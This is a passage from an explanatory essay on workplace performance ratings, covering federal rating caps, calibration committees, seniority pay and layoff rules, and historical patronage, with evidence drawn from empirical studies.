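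### How many people the caps affect

At the pharmaceutical company, executives had to turn down one nominee in seven. The federal caps are much tighter relative to the number of top ratings supervisors have been giving. The table shows how many people would lose a top rating if federal supervisors kept proposing as many as before, based on the most recent figures for each group. The pre-cap figure for senior executives is from Bloomberg Government and covers 2023.

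| | Share proposed for a top rating | Share who can receive one | Share of those proposed who lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceutical company, 2016 | 26% | 22% | 14% |
| Federal staff, five-level scale | 64% | 40% | 38% |
| Federal staff, four-level scale | 90% | 40% | 55% |
| Senior executives | 96% | 30% | 69% |

These figures are averages, and the caps apply to each agency as a whole, so the share will vary between agencies. Supervisors may also propose fewer top ratings because they know about the caps, although OPM tells them to ignore the caps.

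These numbers shouldn't be multiplied by Bond's six extra departures per hundred. Someone who loses a top rating along with half of the office has less reason to take it personally than someone who is the only one to lose it. Federal employees may also be less willing to leave, because they would give up job security and a pension. But OPM's briefing for employees and its essay *Bad Management* both offer the reassurance that "Fully Successful" is a good rating. The pharmaceutical company told its downgraded employees much the same thing, and that didn't stop them from leaving.

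Federal supervisors will also find it harder to make up for a lost rating with money. Government Executive (2025) reports guidance that at least 60% of an agency's bonus money should go to people with a Level 4 or 5. If 40% of employees have such a rating, their average bonus will be at least 2.25 times that of everyone else. This keeps ratings and pay consistent, unlike at the pharmaceutical company, and gives employees a stronger reason to work for a high rating. It also gives them a stronger reason to lobby for one. OPM has since made it easier for agencies to pay bonuses of $25,000, according to Newhouse (2026), in *$25,000 bonuses for top-performing feds?*

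### Who decides, and on what evidence

Agencies can't meet a cap if each supervisor rates alone, so OPM requires them to use calibration committees. OPM announced the final rule on 24 July 2026 and gave agencies about eight weeks, until 20 September, to set up a calibration programme, according to FedManager's *OPM Says New Performance Rating Rules Apply to Current Evaluation Cycle*.

OPM's *Performance Management Officer Manual* (2026) recommends meetings of six to twelve people that last two to four hours and cover 25 to 100 employees. That allows between one and ten minutes for each employee, so the panel has to rely heavily on documents. OPM advises employees who want a higher rating to record their accomplishments and write a self-assessment. The advice is sensible, but it means employees will spend some working time writing about their work, which is a version of the credential-polishing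 that Milgrom and Roberts describe.

OPM is not entirely consistent about the panel's role. According to the manual, the panel should check that the evidence supports the supervisors' ratings, not rate people afresh. But according to OPM's briefing for employees, the panel assigns the final rating within the caps. If the evidence supports a high rating for 50 out of 100 employees and the agency has allotted the group 40, the panel has to deny a high rating to ten employees whose supervisors rated them correctly.

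The manual suggests separating people who did equally good work by asking whose work mattered more to the organisation. In its example, two employees both exceeded their goals, but one supported routine operations while the other led an initiative the department's secretary had made a priority. The panel is supposed to conclude that the second had more impact. The manual also says agencies should adjust for what is possible in someone's position, and it forbids ratings based on personal relationships or political affiliation.

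Rewarding work on the secretary's priorities could serve the public well if the priorities are good. But it also gives ambitious employees a reason to avoid routine work and seek assignments that the leadership is watching. The Chinese graduates did something similar when they knew who would evaluate them. A forced distribution may therefore redirect influence activity more than it reduces it, with employees competing for places on prominent projects instead of the supervisor's goodwill.

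### Objections and the first few months

The American Federation of Government Employees, the largest union of federal workers, objects that agencies will now rate employees against one another and not on their ability, knowledge and skill. It predicts "a popularity contest, not a meritocratic evaluation system". The union is right that a cap makes ratings relative, since one person's high rating can keep someone else from getting one. But the result won't necessarily be a popularity contest. A panel with good evidence could rank people on merit, and popularity could also affect ratings under the old system, in which a single supervisor could give everyone a 5.

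The rule also makes mistaken ratings harder to correct. Once existing union contracts expire, employees can no longer challenge a rating through the grievance procedures their unions negotiated. They can still complain about discrimination or retaliation, and agencies may let them ask for a second look. An error can affect an employee's bonus, promotion or chance of keeping a job in a layoff. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Proposes Overhaul of Federal Employee Job Rating Rules* places the proposal among a series of measures that would make it easier to dismiss federal employees and shrink the government. Employees who see it that way may not believe that "Fully Successful" is a safe rating, even if OPM tells them it is.

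Reports from the first round of ratings are mostly complaints. Heckman (2026), in *‘A rushed and complicated system.’*, describes employees who felt uninformed and managers who were playing a numbers game. Wagner (2026), in *‘It’s The Price is Right’*, reports that a whistleblower told Government Executive that US Citizenship and Immigration Services had imposed a forced distribution in 2025, months before the ban ended. Heckman (2026), in *IRS says it needs top performers*, reports that a division of the Internal Revenue Service warned its staff not to respond to lower ratings this year by "deliberately choosing mediocrity". The warning shows that managers there worried about effort, but not that anyone had stopped trying.

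People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter, so these accounts can't show how common the problems are. The first round is also a poor test of whether the caps make people work harder. Employees learned in July that there might be a limit, but they didn't learn what it was until late September, when the year's work was nearly finished. Any effect on effort should begin to show in fiscal year 2027.

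By then, differences between agencies should give some evidence of the caps' effects. The caps matter a great deal in an agency that used to give high ratings to 90% of its staff, and hardly at all in one that gave few. If resignations rise mainly in the first kind of agency, the caps are a likely cause. But those agencies may differ in other ways, and the government has changed grievance rights, rating scales and the size of its workforce at about the same time. OPM has also ended the survey that produced the 47% figure, according to FedManager, so it will be harder to learn whether employees think the new ratings recognise good work better than the old ones.

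## Calibration committees: what personnel records show

The US government introduced its caps and its calibration committees together, so it will be hard to tell from its records what the committees do on their own. Companies have used such committees for much longer, and some have done so without an enforced cap. Hastings (2011) reported in *Survey: Most Large Firms Calibrate Performance* that 54% of the human resources professionals surveyed worked for organisations that held formal calibration sessions. Grabner and Klein (2020) found a lower rate in Latvia and Lithuania, where 26% of the 61 organisations covered in *Contemporary Performance Evaluation Practices Survey 2019* used committees.

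### From proposal to final rating

Grabner, Künneke and Moers (2020), in *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias*, describe the procedure at a large firm that sells auditing, tax advice and consulting. Each new employee has a supervisor, usually at least two ranks higher, and the human resources department pairs them largely at random. The employee works on several projects a year, and each project leader rates her. At the end of the year:

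1. The supervisor gathers the project ratings and informal comments from project leaders, meets the employee, and settles on an initial rating from 1 to 5.
2. The supervisors and partners of an office meet as a committee. Each supervisor presents their staff and justifies the ratings they propose. Members who have worked with an employee add what they saw, and the committee also looks at figures such as overtime and hours charged to clients.
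3. The committee agrees on a final rating for each employee, relative to her peers. This rating affects her raise and bonus, and it counts towards promotion.
4. The supervisors leave the room, and the remaining members rate them.

The firm's written guidelines called for a forced distribution, but managers told the researchers that committees treated it as advice. The records therefore come closer to showing the effect of calibration alone.

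Under a calibration committee, an employee still has a reason to court her supervisor, who proposes the rating, and the supervisor now has a reason to lobby the committee on behalf of the staff. But Ockenfels, Sliwka and Werner (2024) point out in *Multi-Rater Performance Evaluations and Incentives* that several raters are harder to influence than one. If committee members see her work on different projects, her best strategy may be to work well for all of them, as the Chinese graduates did when they didn't know which boss's evaluation would count. She still benefits from courting her supervisor if the members know her only through him.

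### Lower ratings, closer together

*The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems* (Demeré, Sedatole and Woods, 2019) was the first empirical study of how these committees affect ratings. It used three years of records from the internal audit department of a multinational. According to Emory Business, 110 supervisors proposed more than 1,300 ratings for more than 680 employees, and 12 committees reviewed them. Most committee members were managers one level above the supervisors, and they generally hadn't seen the employees at work.

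The committees changed about 25% of the ratings. Roughly 80% of the changes were downward, and the downward changes were also larger. Committees tended to lower the ratings of supervisors who rated generously and raise those of supervisors who rated harshly. Ratings became more consistent across supervisors and less lenient overall, but they also became more bunched together, which Sedatole says surprised the researchers. In Grabner and Klein's survey, committees also lowered more ratings than they raised (17% versus 6% in the 15 organisations that answered the question).

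Correcting leniency can worsen centrality, as an invented example shows. Two supervisors have four employees each, and the two teams perform equally well. One supervisor rates accurately, while the other adds a point to every rating and gives a 5, two 4s and a 3. The committee cuts the 5 and the 4s by a point each but leaves the 3 alone because it looks unremarkable. The lenient supervisor's team ends up with a 4 and three 3s, which are closer together than the original ratings.

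| | Deserved ratings | Proposed ratings | Final ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient supervisor's team | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 3, 3 |
| Accurate supervisor's team | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 3, 2 |

The overall average falls from 3.5 to about 3.1, close to the deserved average of 3. The gap between the two teams' averages shrinks from a full point to a quarter of a point. But five of the eight employees now have a 3, compared with three employees before, and the weakest person on the lenient supervisor's team has the same rating as two better colleagues. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the ratings are, falls from 0.87 to 0.60.

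Only some of that narrowing is a loss. If the committee had cut the last rating too, all eight would be correct and the standard deviation would be 0.71, still well below 0.87, because part of the original spread reflected the supervisors' different standards rather than the employees' performance. Some of the extra bunching in the audit department may also have come from removing false differences. To measure how much, researchers would need to know how well the auditors performed, which personnel records seldom show.

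Committees can also encourage bunching by asking supervisors to explain their ratings. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Performance Calibration* tells supervisors to prepare to discuss their ratings, especially any 1, 4 or 5. A supervisor short of time can avoid some of that work by proposing a 3.

The researchers also surveyed the multinational's employees. *Employee appraisals and the calibration process*, an article in Strategic Finance about the same research, reports that high performers mostly thought the system was fair, while low performers thought it was unfair and suspected favouritism. The company took this as a sign that the system was working, but people who get good ratings tend to think a system is fair whether or not it judges them accurately. The views of employees whose ratings a committee had cut would be more useful, given that Bond's downgraded nominees quit more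 often than their colleagues.

### A laboratory committee with known performance

Ockenfels and colleagues ran an experiment on 200 people in which they could measure true performance. Employees spent four minutes a round counting the sevens in blocks of digits and solved about eight blocks on average. Supervisors saw a signal made up of the employee's true result plus a random error, typically about three blocks in either direction, and earned more the closer their rating was to the true result. Some supervisors worked alone with one signal. Others worked in groups of three, each with a separate signal, and agreed on a rating in a chatroom. A third set of supervisors worked alone but saw three signals.

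In the last five rounds, when the rating also set the employee's pay, supervisors with one signal were wrong by 2.37 blocks on average. Committees of three were wrong by 1.75, significantly less (p = 0.013). Individuals with three signals did about as well, with an average error of 1.52. The committees' advantage therefore seems to have come from having more information rather than from the discussion.

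Better information should also reduce centrality. Suppose a signal puts someone above the average. Some of that difference is probably luck, so a sensible evaluator believes only part of it. With *M* independent signals, that part is

*M*σ² / (*M*σ² + *s*²)

where σ² is the variance of true performance and *s*² is the variance of the error in each signal. With the experiment's numbers, this comes to 0.53 for one signal and 0.77 for three. If the signals put an employee four blocks above average, one supervisor should rate her about two blocks above it, and a committee about three. Real participants followed the same pattern, though they were somewhat more cautious than the formula recommends.

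So committees that pool knowledge should spread ratings out, but in the audit department the ratings narrowed. A plausible reason is that its committee members knew a lot about the supervisors' standards and little about the employees. They could see which supervisors were lenient, but they had no new evidence to justify placing an employee further from the average.

The laboratory committees also had no reason to argue. Their members were strangers to the employee and were paid only if they all gave the same rating, and they agreed in 269 of 270 cases. Pooling their opinions helped because their errors were independent. If three people share a mistaken impression, averaging their opinions won't remove it. The same applies to panels of AI evaluators.

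More accurate ratings may also have made people work harder. In the last two rounds, employees with a committee solved about one more block than those with a single supervisor, after adjusting for earlier performance, but the statistical evidence for this difference is weak.

### When committees leave ratings alone

The committees accepted three-quarters of the supervisors' ratings. They were less likely to change a rating when the employee was further below them in the hierarchy. Demeré and colleagues consider this a good use of knowledge, since these are the employees supervisors know best relative to the committee. Junior employees' ratings therefore also depend most on their supervisor's opinion, so they may have the most to gain from winning the supervisor's favor.

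A calibration committee may be useful even when it changes no ratings. Lillis, Malina and Mundy, in *The Role of Subjectivity in Mitigating Incentive Contracting Risks*, interviewed managers at four large firms, three of which used calibration panels. The panels usually confirmed the supervisors' ratings, but the firms valued the review because it made them more certain that the ratings were right. Personnel records can't show this benefit, because an approved rating looks the same as one that nobody checked. It is also unclear from the interviews whether the extra confidence was justified.

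### How supervisors respond

*Why Managers Shouldn't Have the Final Say in Performance Reviews*, by Demeré and colleagues in Harvard Business Review, reports that supervisors in the audit department adjusted to the committees' changes. When a committee had raised an employee's rating, the supervisor's proposed rating the next year reflected the full increase, but when it had lowered one, the proposal reflected only part of the decrease.

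Demeré and colleagues describe this as learning. Some of it might have happened anyway, because an unusually high or low rating one year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. But that wouldn't easily explain why supervisors followed the increases more fully than the cuts. They were probably glad to have permission to be generous and reluctant to give bad news.

Supervisors might also become more lenient because they expect a committee. Patterson (2023), in *Calibration Committees and Rating Distribution Guidance Effects on Leniency Bias*, tested this in a 2×2 online experiment that varied whether supervisors expected a committee of their peers to review their ratings and whether they had guidance on how ratings should be distributed. Supervisors who expected a committee tended to be more lenient, especially towards low performers. Guidance reduced leniency towards both low and high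 performers, and for low performers it also weakened the effect of expecting a committee.

One possible explanation is that a supervisor who expects the committee to take a point off may add one first. If that happens in real firms, the records make committees look better than they are. Demeré and colleagues compare ratings before and after the committee met, so any points supervisors added because they expected a review would count as leniency the committee corrected. A fairer test would compare the final ratings with those of similar supervisors who had no committee. Patterson's result is tentative, since people rating online had no real staff to protect and no career at stake, but it is a good reason not to measure a committee's success by the number of ratings it lowers.

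### Rating the supervisors

Haggling is less attractive if the committee can punish it. Grabner and colleagues examined the professional services firm's records from 2010 to 2012 for 952 supervisors, who typically had about three employees each.

These supervisors had something to gain from inflated ratings. If a supervisor's staff averaged a point higher in the final ratings, the supervisor's own rating was about 0.08 points higher on the five-point scale, after allowing for several other measures of performance. Grabner and colleagues explain why the firm could not remove this motive by promising to ignore the staff's ratings when it rated the supervisor. If supervisors believed the promise, they would have no reason to inflate ratings, and the ratings they gave would become good evidence of how well they supervise. The committee would then want to use that evidence, so supervisors should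 not believe the promise.

The committee seems instead to have penalised inflation. When it cut a supervisor's proposed ratings by more than average, the supervisor's own rating was also about 0.08 points lower. A supervisor gained roughly that much from a whole extra point for the staff, so inflating ratings made little sense unless it was likely to go unnoticed.

Some supervisors submitted initial ratings only for their best people and left the others for discussion at the meeting. The ratings they themselves received were about 0.23 points lower. But this happened in only about 28 of the 471 cases the researchers could check, so the size of that penalty is uncertain.

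The committee also appears to have rewarded supervisors who differentiated between their staff in their ratings. The firm promoted about 22% of supervisors a year. Supervisors at the 75th percentile for spread of ratings were about 28% more likely to be promoted than those at the 25th. Grabner and colleagues see this as a reward for skill, because the ability to give honest bad news matters even more in a senior job.

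This arrangement holds supervisors accountable for their ratings while still letting them use their judgement. Under a forced distribution, a supervisor with four excellent employees may be unable to give all four a top rating, however good the evidence. At this firm, the supervisor could propose four top ratings and risked a penalty only if the committee disagreed. The committee could judge such proposals reasonably well because its members had often worked with the employees.

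The records show when the committee disagreed with a supervisor, but not who was right. A supervisor who had excellent staff but argued badly for their ratings would look the same as one who had inflated them. Bunched ratings aren't proof of poor supervision either. One partner told the researchers that "it is striking when a supervisor only has good subordinates", but it shouldn't be striking when the supervisor has only three. If half of a firm's employees are good and it assigns them at random, one in eight teams of three will consist entirely of good people. The committee seems to have made some allowance for this, since the link between the spread of ratings and promotion was stronger for supervisors with more staff.

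Rewarding supervisors for spreading out their ratings also gives ambitious ones a reason to invent differences between employees. Grabner and colleagues think spread is hard to fake, because a supervisor has to give somebody a low rating and face the consequences. That will deter some supervisors, but others may decide that a promotion is worth an awkward conversation, and the employee who gets the low rating will suffer for it.

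The penalties may have changed supervisors' behaviour. Those whose ratings the committee had cut substantially were about 50% less likely to have them cut again the following year. Here too, some improvement would be likely even without a penalty, and the researchers say that three years of data is too little to study learning properly.

### Whose ratings survive

A committee of peers has less reason to be strict, because its members are supervisors with their own staff to protect. Bol, De Aguiar and Lill, in *Calibration in the Performance Evaluation Process* (2025), studied such committees using records and surveys covering 737 employees and 114 supervisors at one company. They found evidence that supervisors were strategic about what they told the committee, which reduced the information shared. Supervisors who could more easily avoid scrutiny and defend their ratings had fewer ratings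 changed. Their employees received higher final ratings than others, even after the researchers controlled for performance.

*Why do performance evaluations become biased*, a summary of Bol's research, reports that committees favoured employees whose supervisors had influence in the organisation or belonged to an informal alliance, such as a group from the same functional area, over equally good employees whose supervisors had less influence or fewer allies. Committees generally changed more ratings when members knew more about each other's employees, but this effect was weaker when the supervisor was influential. Colleagues may have kept quiet about ratings they knew were too high.

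This gives some support to McEntire's expectation that calibration rewards managers who are good at politics. But Bol and colleagues infer the politics mostly from which supervisors' ratings the committee left unchanged. They did not count favours or record what supervisors said to each other before the meeting. Influential supervisors might also attract better staff, or judge them more accurately, in ways the controls missed.

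A company is unlikely to notice the problem from its overall ratings. If a committee has to cut ten high ratings and takes all ten from the teams of newly arrived supervisors, the distribution will look exactly as management wanted. In an earlier version of the study, Bol and colleagues (2019) therefore warn firms not to overestimate the accuracy of calibrated ratings when deciding on promotions.

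Bol's summary recommends adding senior managers to committees of peers, training everyone in a common standard, and having human resources watch for patterns in whose ratings change. Senior managers have less reason to protect a colleague's staff, but they know less about those employees and rely more on what the supervisors choose to present. A firm can reduce this problem if several of its people have worked with the same employee, as at the professional services firm.

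## Natural experiments with seniority rules and compressed pay

A seniority rule leaves managers no part of the decision, unlike a cap or a calibration committee. When an organisation adopts or abandons such a rule, we can therefore learn a good deal about how managers use discretion. The best evidence comes from changes that legislatures impose, because firms that choose rigid rules may have been doing badly anyway, as Powell's model implies.

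Reforms rarely change one thing at a time. A government that abolishes seniority pay may also cut its budget or weaken unions, and employees will respond to those changes too. Some may leave, which makes effort harder to measure but shows whom a rule attracts or drives away.

### Does pay that rises with service reflect better work?

Seniority pay would cost a firm little if employees improved with experience as fast as their pay rose. Medoff and Abraham tested this for managers and professionals at two large American corporations in *Experience, Performance, and Earnings* (1980). Among people in the same grade, those with more experience earned considerably more, but their performance ratings were no higher, or even lower.

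Promotion could produce this pattern even if everyone improved with experience. Suppose a firm promotes its best analysts after three years. Those who are still analysts after ten years are the ones it passed over, and they will look mediocre next to the newcomers. Medoff and Abraham therefore also followed employees of one corporation over time in a second paper the following year. Performance still explained much less of the growth in pay than it would have if people earned more because they had become more productive.

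They acknowledge that this conclusion depends on the ratings being accurate. If supervisors expect more of experienced staff, those staff could do better work than their colleagues and still get the same ratings. Harry Holzer found the opposite in *The Determinants of Employee Productivity and Earnings*, where experience and length of service were associated with higher productivity as well as higher wages. So pay can rise with service without performance rising to match, but we shouldn't assume that it usually does.

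None of these studies observed lobbying, and a firm might have other reasons to pay for length of service. It could pay people less than they produce when they are young and more when they are older, so that they have something to lose if they slack or leave. That arrangement works only if employees trust the firm to pay them more later.

### Wisconsin abandons the salary schedule

In most American school districts, a schedule sets each teacher's salary by years of experience and highest degree, so good and bad teachers with the same experience and degree earn the same. In June 2011 Wisconsin's legislature passed Act 10, which stopped unions from negotiating these schedules and let each district decide how to pay its teachers. By 2015 about half of the districts whose staff handbooks were available had dropped their schedules. Biasi (2021) studied the effects of this change in *The Labor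 Market for Teachers under Different Pay Schemes*.

Act 10 was a budget law that also made teachers pay more towards their pensions and health insurance, cut state aid to schools, and required unions to win an election every year to keep their status. These changes reached every district, so they can't easily explain why the two groups of districts diverged. A bigger worry is that each district chose its own pay system. The ones that chose flexible pay had higher property values and fewer poor pupils, although Biasi's 2018 working paper of the same title found that the two groups had followed similar trends before the reform. The published version also uses the old union agreements, which stayed valid after the reform and expired in different years. The differences in timing were effectively random, according to Biasi's own summary in Education Next, *Wisconsin's Act 10, Flexible Pay, and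 the Impact on Teacher Labor Markets*.

The working paper compares two neighbouring districts. Appleton switched to flexible pay and Oshkosh kept its schedule. The table gives the range of salaries for a teacher with a master's degree and four years' experience:

| | Before Act 10 | After Act 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Appleton (flexible pay) | $46,500 to $49,000 | $44,000 to $68,000 |
| Oshkosh (seniority pay) | $42,000 to $49,000 | $39,000 to $43,000 |

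Four teachers moved from Oshkosh to Appleton in the four years before the reform, and ten did in the four years after it. All ten were above the median for value-added, a measure of how much a teacher raises pupils' test scores, and their pay rose by an average of 16%. The five teachers who moved from Appleton to Oshkosh were all below the median and got no significant raise.

### Did the districts know who their good teachers were?

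Wisconsin's districts didn't calculate value-added, so they had to rely on what administrators could see. Even so, Biasi found that after Act 10 the better teachers in flexible-pay districts began to earn more than their colleagues, with no clear sign of this in seniority-pay districts. This is some of the best evidence that managers' judgement contains information about performance.

The link was weak, though. A teacher one standard deviation better than average earned about 0.5% more, or roughly $260 a year at the average salary. This may be partly because the measure is noisy, since the state's data linked teachers to a whole grade of pupils rather than to their own class. Districts also told Biasi they wanted to reward other things, such as leadership and preparation.

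Teachers across the state sorted themselves much as they did between Appleton and Oshkosh. After the reform, better teachers became less likely than weaker ones to leave a flexible-pay district for a seniority-pay district, and the statistical evidence for this is strong. There is also some evidence, significant only at the 10% level in the working paper, that better teachers moved towards flexible pay and that weaker ones in flexible-pay districts left Wisconsin's public schools altogether.

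Teachers who stayed in their districts also improved more under flexible pay, which Biasi interprets as greater effort. In the working paper, this improvement accounts for about 40% of the districts' gain in teacher quality, and changes in who taught there account for the other 60%. According to Education Next, test scores in flexible-pay districts rose by 0.05 standard deviations relative to the others over five years, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Teachers had less reason than usual to coach pupils for the test, because no rule tied their pay to the scores, but administrators could presumably still consider a school's results when deciding on raises.

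Some of the gain came at the expense of the districts that kept their schedules. When Biasi simulated every district switching, good teachers had much less reason to move, and the workforce improved much less. All of the remaining improvement came from weaker teachers leaving the profession. The simulation leaves out effort and any effect on who decides to become a teacher. In a further study, Biasi, Chao Fu and John Stromme conclude that flexible pay could leave disadvantaged pupils with less access to good teachers, because their districts can't afford to compete for those teachers.

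The reform also shows how much senior employees value a seniority schedule. Among teachers old enough to claim a pension, the share retiring each year rose from 15% to 34%. Education Next attributes a little under half of the increase to higher pension contributions and the rest to flexible pay, which cut these teachers' salaries by 7.5% and so reduced their future pensions. They had spent their careers under a system that promised more money later. If a firm drops its seniority rule, younger staff may be slower to believe its later promises.

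### Who asked for more money

Biasi's study of sorting and effort doesn't measure lobbying, but a second study of Act 10, by Biasi and Heather Sarsons (2022), comes much closer. They compared men and women with the same experience and qualifications who taught the same subject and grade in the same district. While the schedules were in force, men and women earned the same. Once the agreements expired and districts could set pay individually, women began to earn less. The gap was small on average but wider among younger teachers. Education Next reports that if the gap lasted for a 35-year career, a woman would lose a full year's pay, or about 3% of her career earnings.

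Biasi and Sarsons then surveyed Wisconsin's public school teachers and asked whether they had ever negotiated their pay. Women were less likely than men to have negotiated or to expect to in future. Among teachers who had not negotiated, women were 31% more likely than men to say they felt uncomfortable negotiating. Women did not rate their own teaching lower than men did, or expect less from a negotiation.

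Asking for a raise is an influence activity. Under a salary schedule it would have been pointless, because nobody had the power to grant one. Act 10 created that power, and pay came to depend partly on who was willing to ask. Most research on influence costs has to infer lobbying from its results, but here the researchers used a survey to ask about one form of it directly. The answers are self-reports, and they can't show how much of the gap negotiation caused. The researchers estimate, however, that differences in bargaining could produce a gap of up to 12%, which would be more than enough to account for the one observed.

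The time teachers spend asking for raises probably matters less than the risk that districts may give the money to the wrong people. Women's value-added was slightly higher than men's, so better teaching doesn't explain the pay gap. After the reform, higher value-added raised men's pay but not women's. The districts' ability to recognise good teachers therefore seems to have helped only men, although most teachers are women.

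Male superintendents may also have favoured men when giving raises. The gap was close to zero in schools with a female principal and in districts with a female superintendent, and substantial where men were in charge. But the survey found the same pattern in who negotiated. Men were more likely than women to bargain with a male superintendent, and equally likely to bargain with a female one. Some employees may have found it easier to approach a boss who was like them. That may also have happened in the Chinese experiment, where evaluators favoured graduates from their own home county only when the graduates knew who was evaluating them. The Wisconsin data can't distinguish this from male superintendents being readier to agree to men's requests, since men may have asked more often because they expected a yes.

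In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Performance pay* (2021), Biasi called for "some caution" about using flexible pay without corrections, but doesn't conclude that districts should return to their pay schedules.

### Layoffs by judgement

Seniority also decided most American teacher layoffs in the Great Recession. Under a rule often called "last in, first out", districts dismissed the newest teachers first. In 2009 and 2010, the Charlotte-Mecklenburg district in North Carolina let principals use their judgement instead. In *Teacher layoffs, teacher quality and student achievement*, Kraft (2015) studied which teachers the principals chose to lay off.

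Principals mainly laid off teachers who had come back from retirement, had joined after the school year began, lacked a full licence, had no tenure or performed poorly. They didn't simply dismiss the most senior teachers, who cost the most. Junior teachers lost their jobs most often, and Education Week (2015) reports that 84% of those laid off were on probation. But principals also selected weaker teachers at every level of seniority.

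Kraft then compared grades within the same school that had lost different kinds of teacher. According to the Fordham Institute's *How teacher layoffs affect student achievement*, the damage to pupils' results depended on how effective the departing teacher had been, and length of service predicted the damage poorly. The Institute adds that principals' evaluations were a good way to identify whom to dismiss, though value-added scores might have helped.

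The district also needed fewer layoffs than it would have under last in, first out, because new teachers earn the least. According to Kraft's estimates, reported by NCTQ, a research group on teacher policy, the district saved more than $30 million by dismissing 645 people chosen by principals, or more than $46,000 per layoff. Last in, first out would have saved $25 million by dismissing 781, or about $32,000 per layoff. Education Next reports that Dan Goldhaber and Roddy Theobald reached a similar conclusion for Washington state, although they were estimating what a different rule would have done there.

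Kraft did not observe lobbying. Some principals may have protected their friends, and this would show up in the results only if those friends taught badly. Budget cuts also come suddenly, so teachers have less time to win the principal's favor than they would under a permanent system. Still, a principal who keeps a weak teacher out of friendship then has to run the school with that teacher, which is a good reason to choose carefully.

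Seniority rules can also be unfair. *The Inequitable Effects of Teacher Layoffs* (Kraft and Bleiberg, 2021) reviewed the research on layoffs in that recession and found that seniority rules disproportionately dismiss teachers of colour, because more of them are early in their careers. The pay schedule in Wisconsin protected women from a pay gap, but a rule based only on length of service will hurt any group that has only recently begun to enter the profession.

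### When the top job is out of reach

The Indian Administrative Service, the country's elite civil service, shows how a seniority rule affects effort over a whole career. Officers enter by competition, are promoted partly on length of service and retire at a fixed age. Suppose, with invented figures, that they become eligible for the highest posts after 32 years and retire at 58. An officer who joined at 23 would be eligible at 55, but one who joined at 28 would not be eligible until 60 and so would have no chance of reaching those posts from the day they joined.

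Bertrand, Burgess and colleagues (2019), in *The Glittering Prizes*, compared officers who could reach the top posts before retirement with those who could not. In a national survey, people who dealt with the service rated the officers without a chance as less effective, and the government was more likely to suspend them. Officers who join late might differ in other ways, so the researchers also studied a reform that raised the retirement age, which put the top posts within reach of more officers. The differences then shrank, which suggests that the lack of prospects was at least part of the cause.

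Under a seniority rule, competition for the few top posts can still motivate officers, but the rule excludes some of them in advance. In Sierra Leone, too, the health workers with a realistic chance of promotion responded most when promotion began to depend on performance.

Bertrand and colleagues did not observe lobbying, and their survey measured reputation, which an ambitious officer might improve by building relationships with the right people as well as by working harder. Suspensions are firmer evidence, since an officer would hardly be suspended for failing to flatter a survey respondent, but politicians may have had their own reasons for suspending officers.

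Politicians keep some discretion over these careers despite the seniority rule. *Traveling Agents*, which uses the career histories of 2,800 officers between 1980 and 2004, points out that politicians decide who gets the important posts and prefer people they can control. Junior officers can then get ahead through loyalty to a politician and have less reason to build their skills. This is a theory of influence activity, and career histories can show its effects but don't record officers courting politicians.

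Xu, Bertrand and Burgess found something similar in *Social Proximity and Bureaucrat Performance*, using a rule that assigns officers to states regardless of their wishes. Officers assigned to their home state were seen as more corrupt and less able to resist political pressure, yet they were more likely to be promoted late in their careers. Incoming Chief Ministers, who head the state governments, particularly favoured officers from their own home district. Lobbying is again only one possible explanation.

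### Patronage in the British Empire and the Royal Navy

Many civil service rules exist to prevent patronage, the practice of appointing people to public office at one's own discretion. Two studies of British history reach opposite conclusions about whether patronage did any harm.

In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2018) examined the governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Some colonies paid their governor much more than others, and for part of this period the minister in London could choose who governed each colony. Governors with social ties to the minister were more likely to get a better-paid colony. Once there, they granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less.

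Well-connected governors may have been less able to begin with, so Xu's 2017 draft uses the turnover of ministers in London to separate ability from connections. A governor could have ties to one minister and none to the next, which let Xu compare the same man with and without ties. The gaps in promotion and performance also disappeared after the government abolished patronage appointments. This suggests that the ties affected how hard a governor tried, or what he thought he could get away with.

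Revenue measures a governor's performance by London's standards, and people in the colony may have been glad to pay less tax. But connected governors also invested less. Xu (2019), in *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity*, found that countries that had more patronage governors are still worse at raising revenue.

Horatio Nelson joined the Royal Navy at 12, on his uncle's ship. The same uncle later chaired the panel for an examination Nelson had to pass, and at 21 Nelson was in charge of 200 men, as VoxEU recounts. In *Patronage for Productivity*, Voth and Xu collected the battle records of more than 5,800 officers who rose to the top of the navy between 1690 and 1849. Officers with family ties to the people promoting them did better in battle than those without.

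The difference probably has much to do with what officials stood to lose by making a bad appointment. When a ship captured an enemy vessel, the navy sold the prize and divided the money, and Friedman notes in *History, Institutions and Economics* that the admiral in command received a share. An admiral who promoted an incompetent nephew would capture fewer ships and receive less prize money, and he might also lose a battle. A minister in London lost nothing comparable when a friend he had appointed in a distant colony collected too little tax, and the minister might have left office before anyone noticed.

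The appointees also had different incentives. A captain received a large share of the prize money, so he had a reason to fight hard no matter how he got his ship. Xu, writing for the economists' society SIOE, observes that public organisations tend to have low turnover and no performance pay, which could make connections matter more. A colonial governor with a friend in London might expect promotion whether he worked or not.

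Admirals may also have known more about the people they promoted. An uncle who had sailed with his nephew for years would know how he behaved under fire. Voth and Xu found in *Legacy on Deck* that the sons of naval officers captured about a third more enemy ships than other officers, even when their patron had died. Better ships or postings don't explain the difference, so family ties seem to have been associated with real skill.

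That finding complicates the case for patronage, because comparing averages can't show that an admiral chose fairly. If officers' sons were much better on average, he could have held them to a lower standard than everyone else and the ones he promoted would still have outperformed the rest. Prize money didn't make every admiral a good judge, since Voth and Xu found large differences between admirals and speak of both "good" and "bad" patronage.

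The explanation from prize money is that decision makers choose well when they lose out if the organisation does badly. Nobody has tested this by changing only the admirals' share, but it fits the other cases. Principals in Charlotte had to keep working with the teachers they retained, and they chose well. India's Chief Ministers may have gained from officers who gave in to political pressure, and they promoted those officers.

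Neither historical study observed lobbying. Someone with a family or social tie to a patron was in a position to ask for a favour, but the patron could equally have offered it unasked. In that case, stopping employees from lobbying would have changed nothing, and only limits on the patron's authority would have helped.

### When everyone can see the salaries

Pay can also become more equal without a rule requiring it. Obloj and Zenger (2022), in *The influence of pay transparency*, followed about 100,000 American academics from 1997 to 2017. The academics' salaries became easy to see at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare universities where this had happened with those where it had not yet happened.

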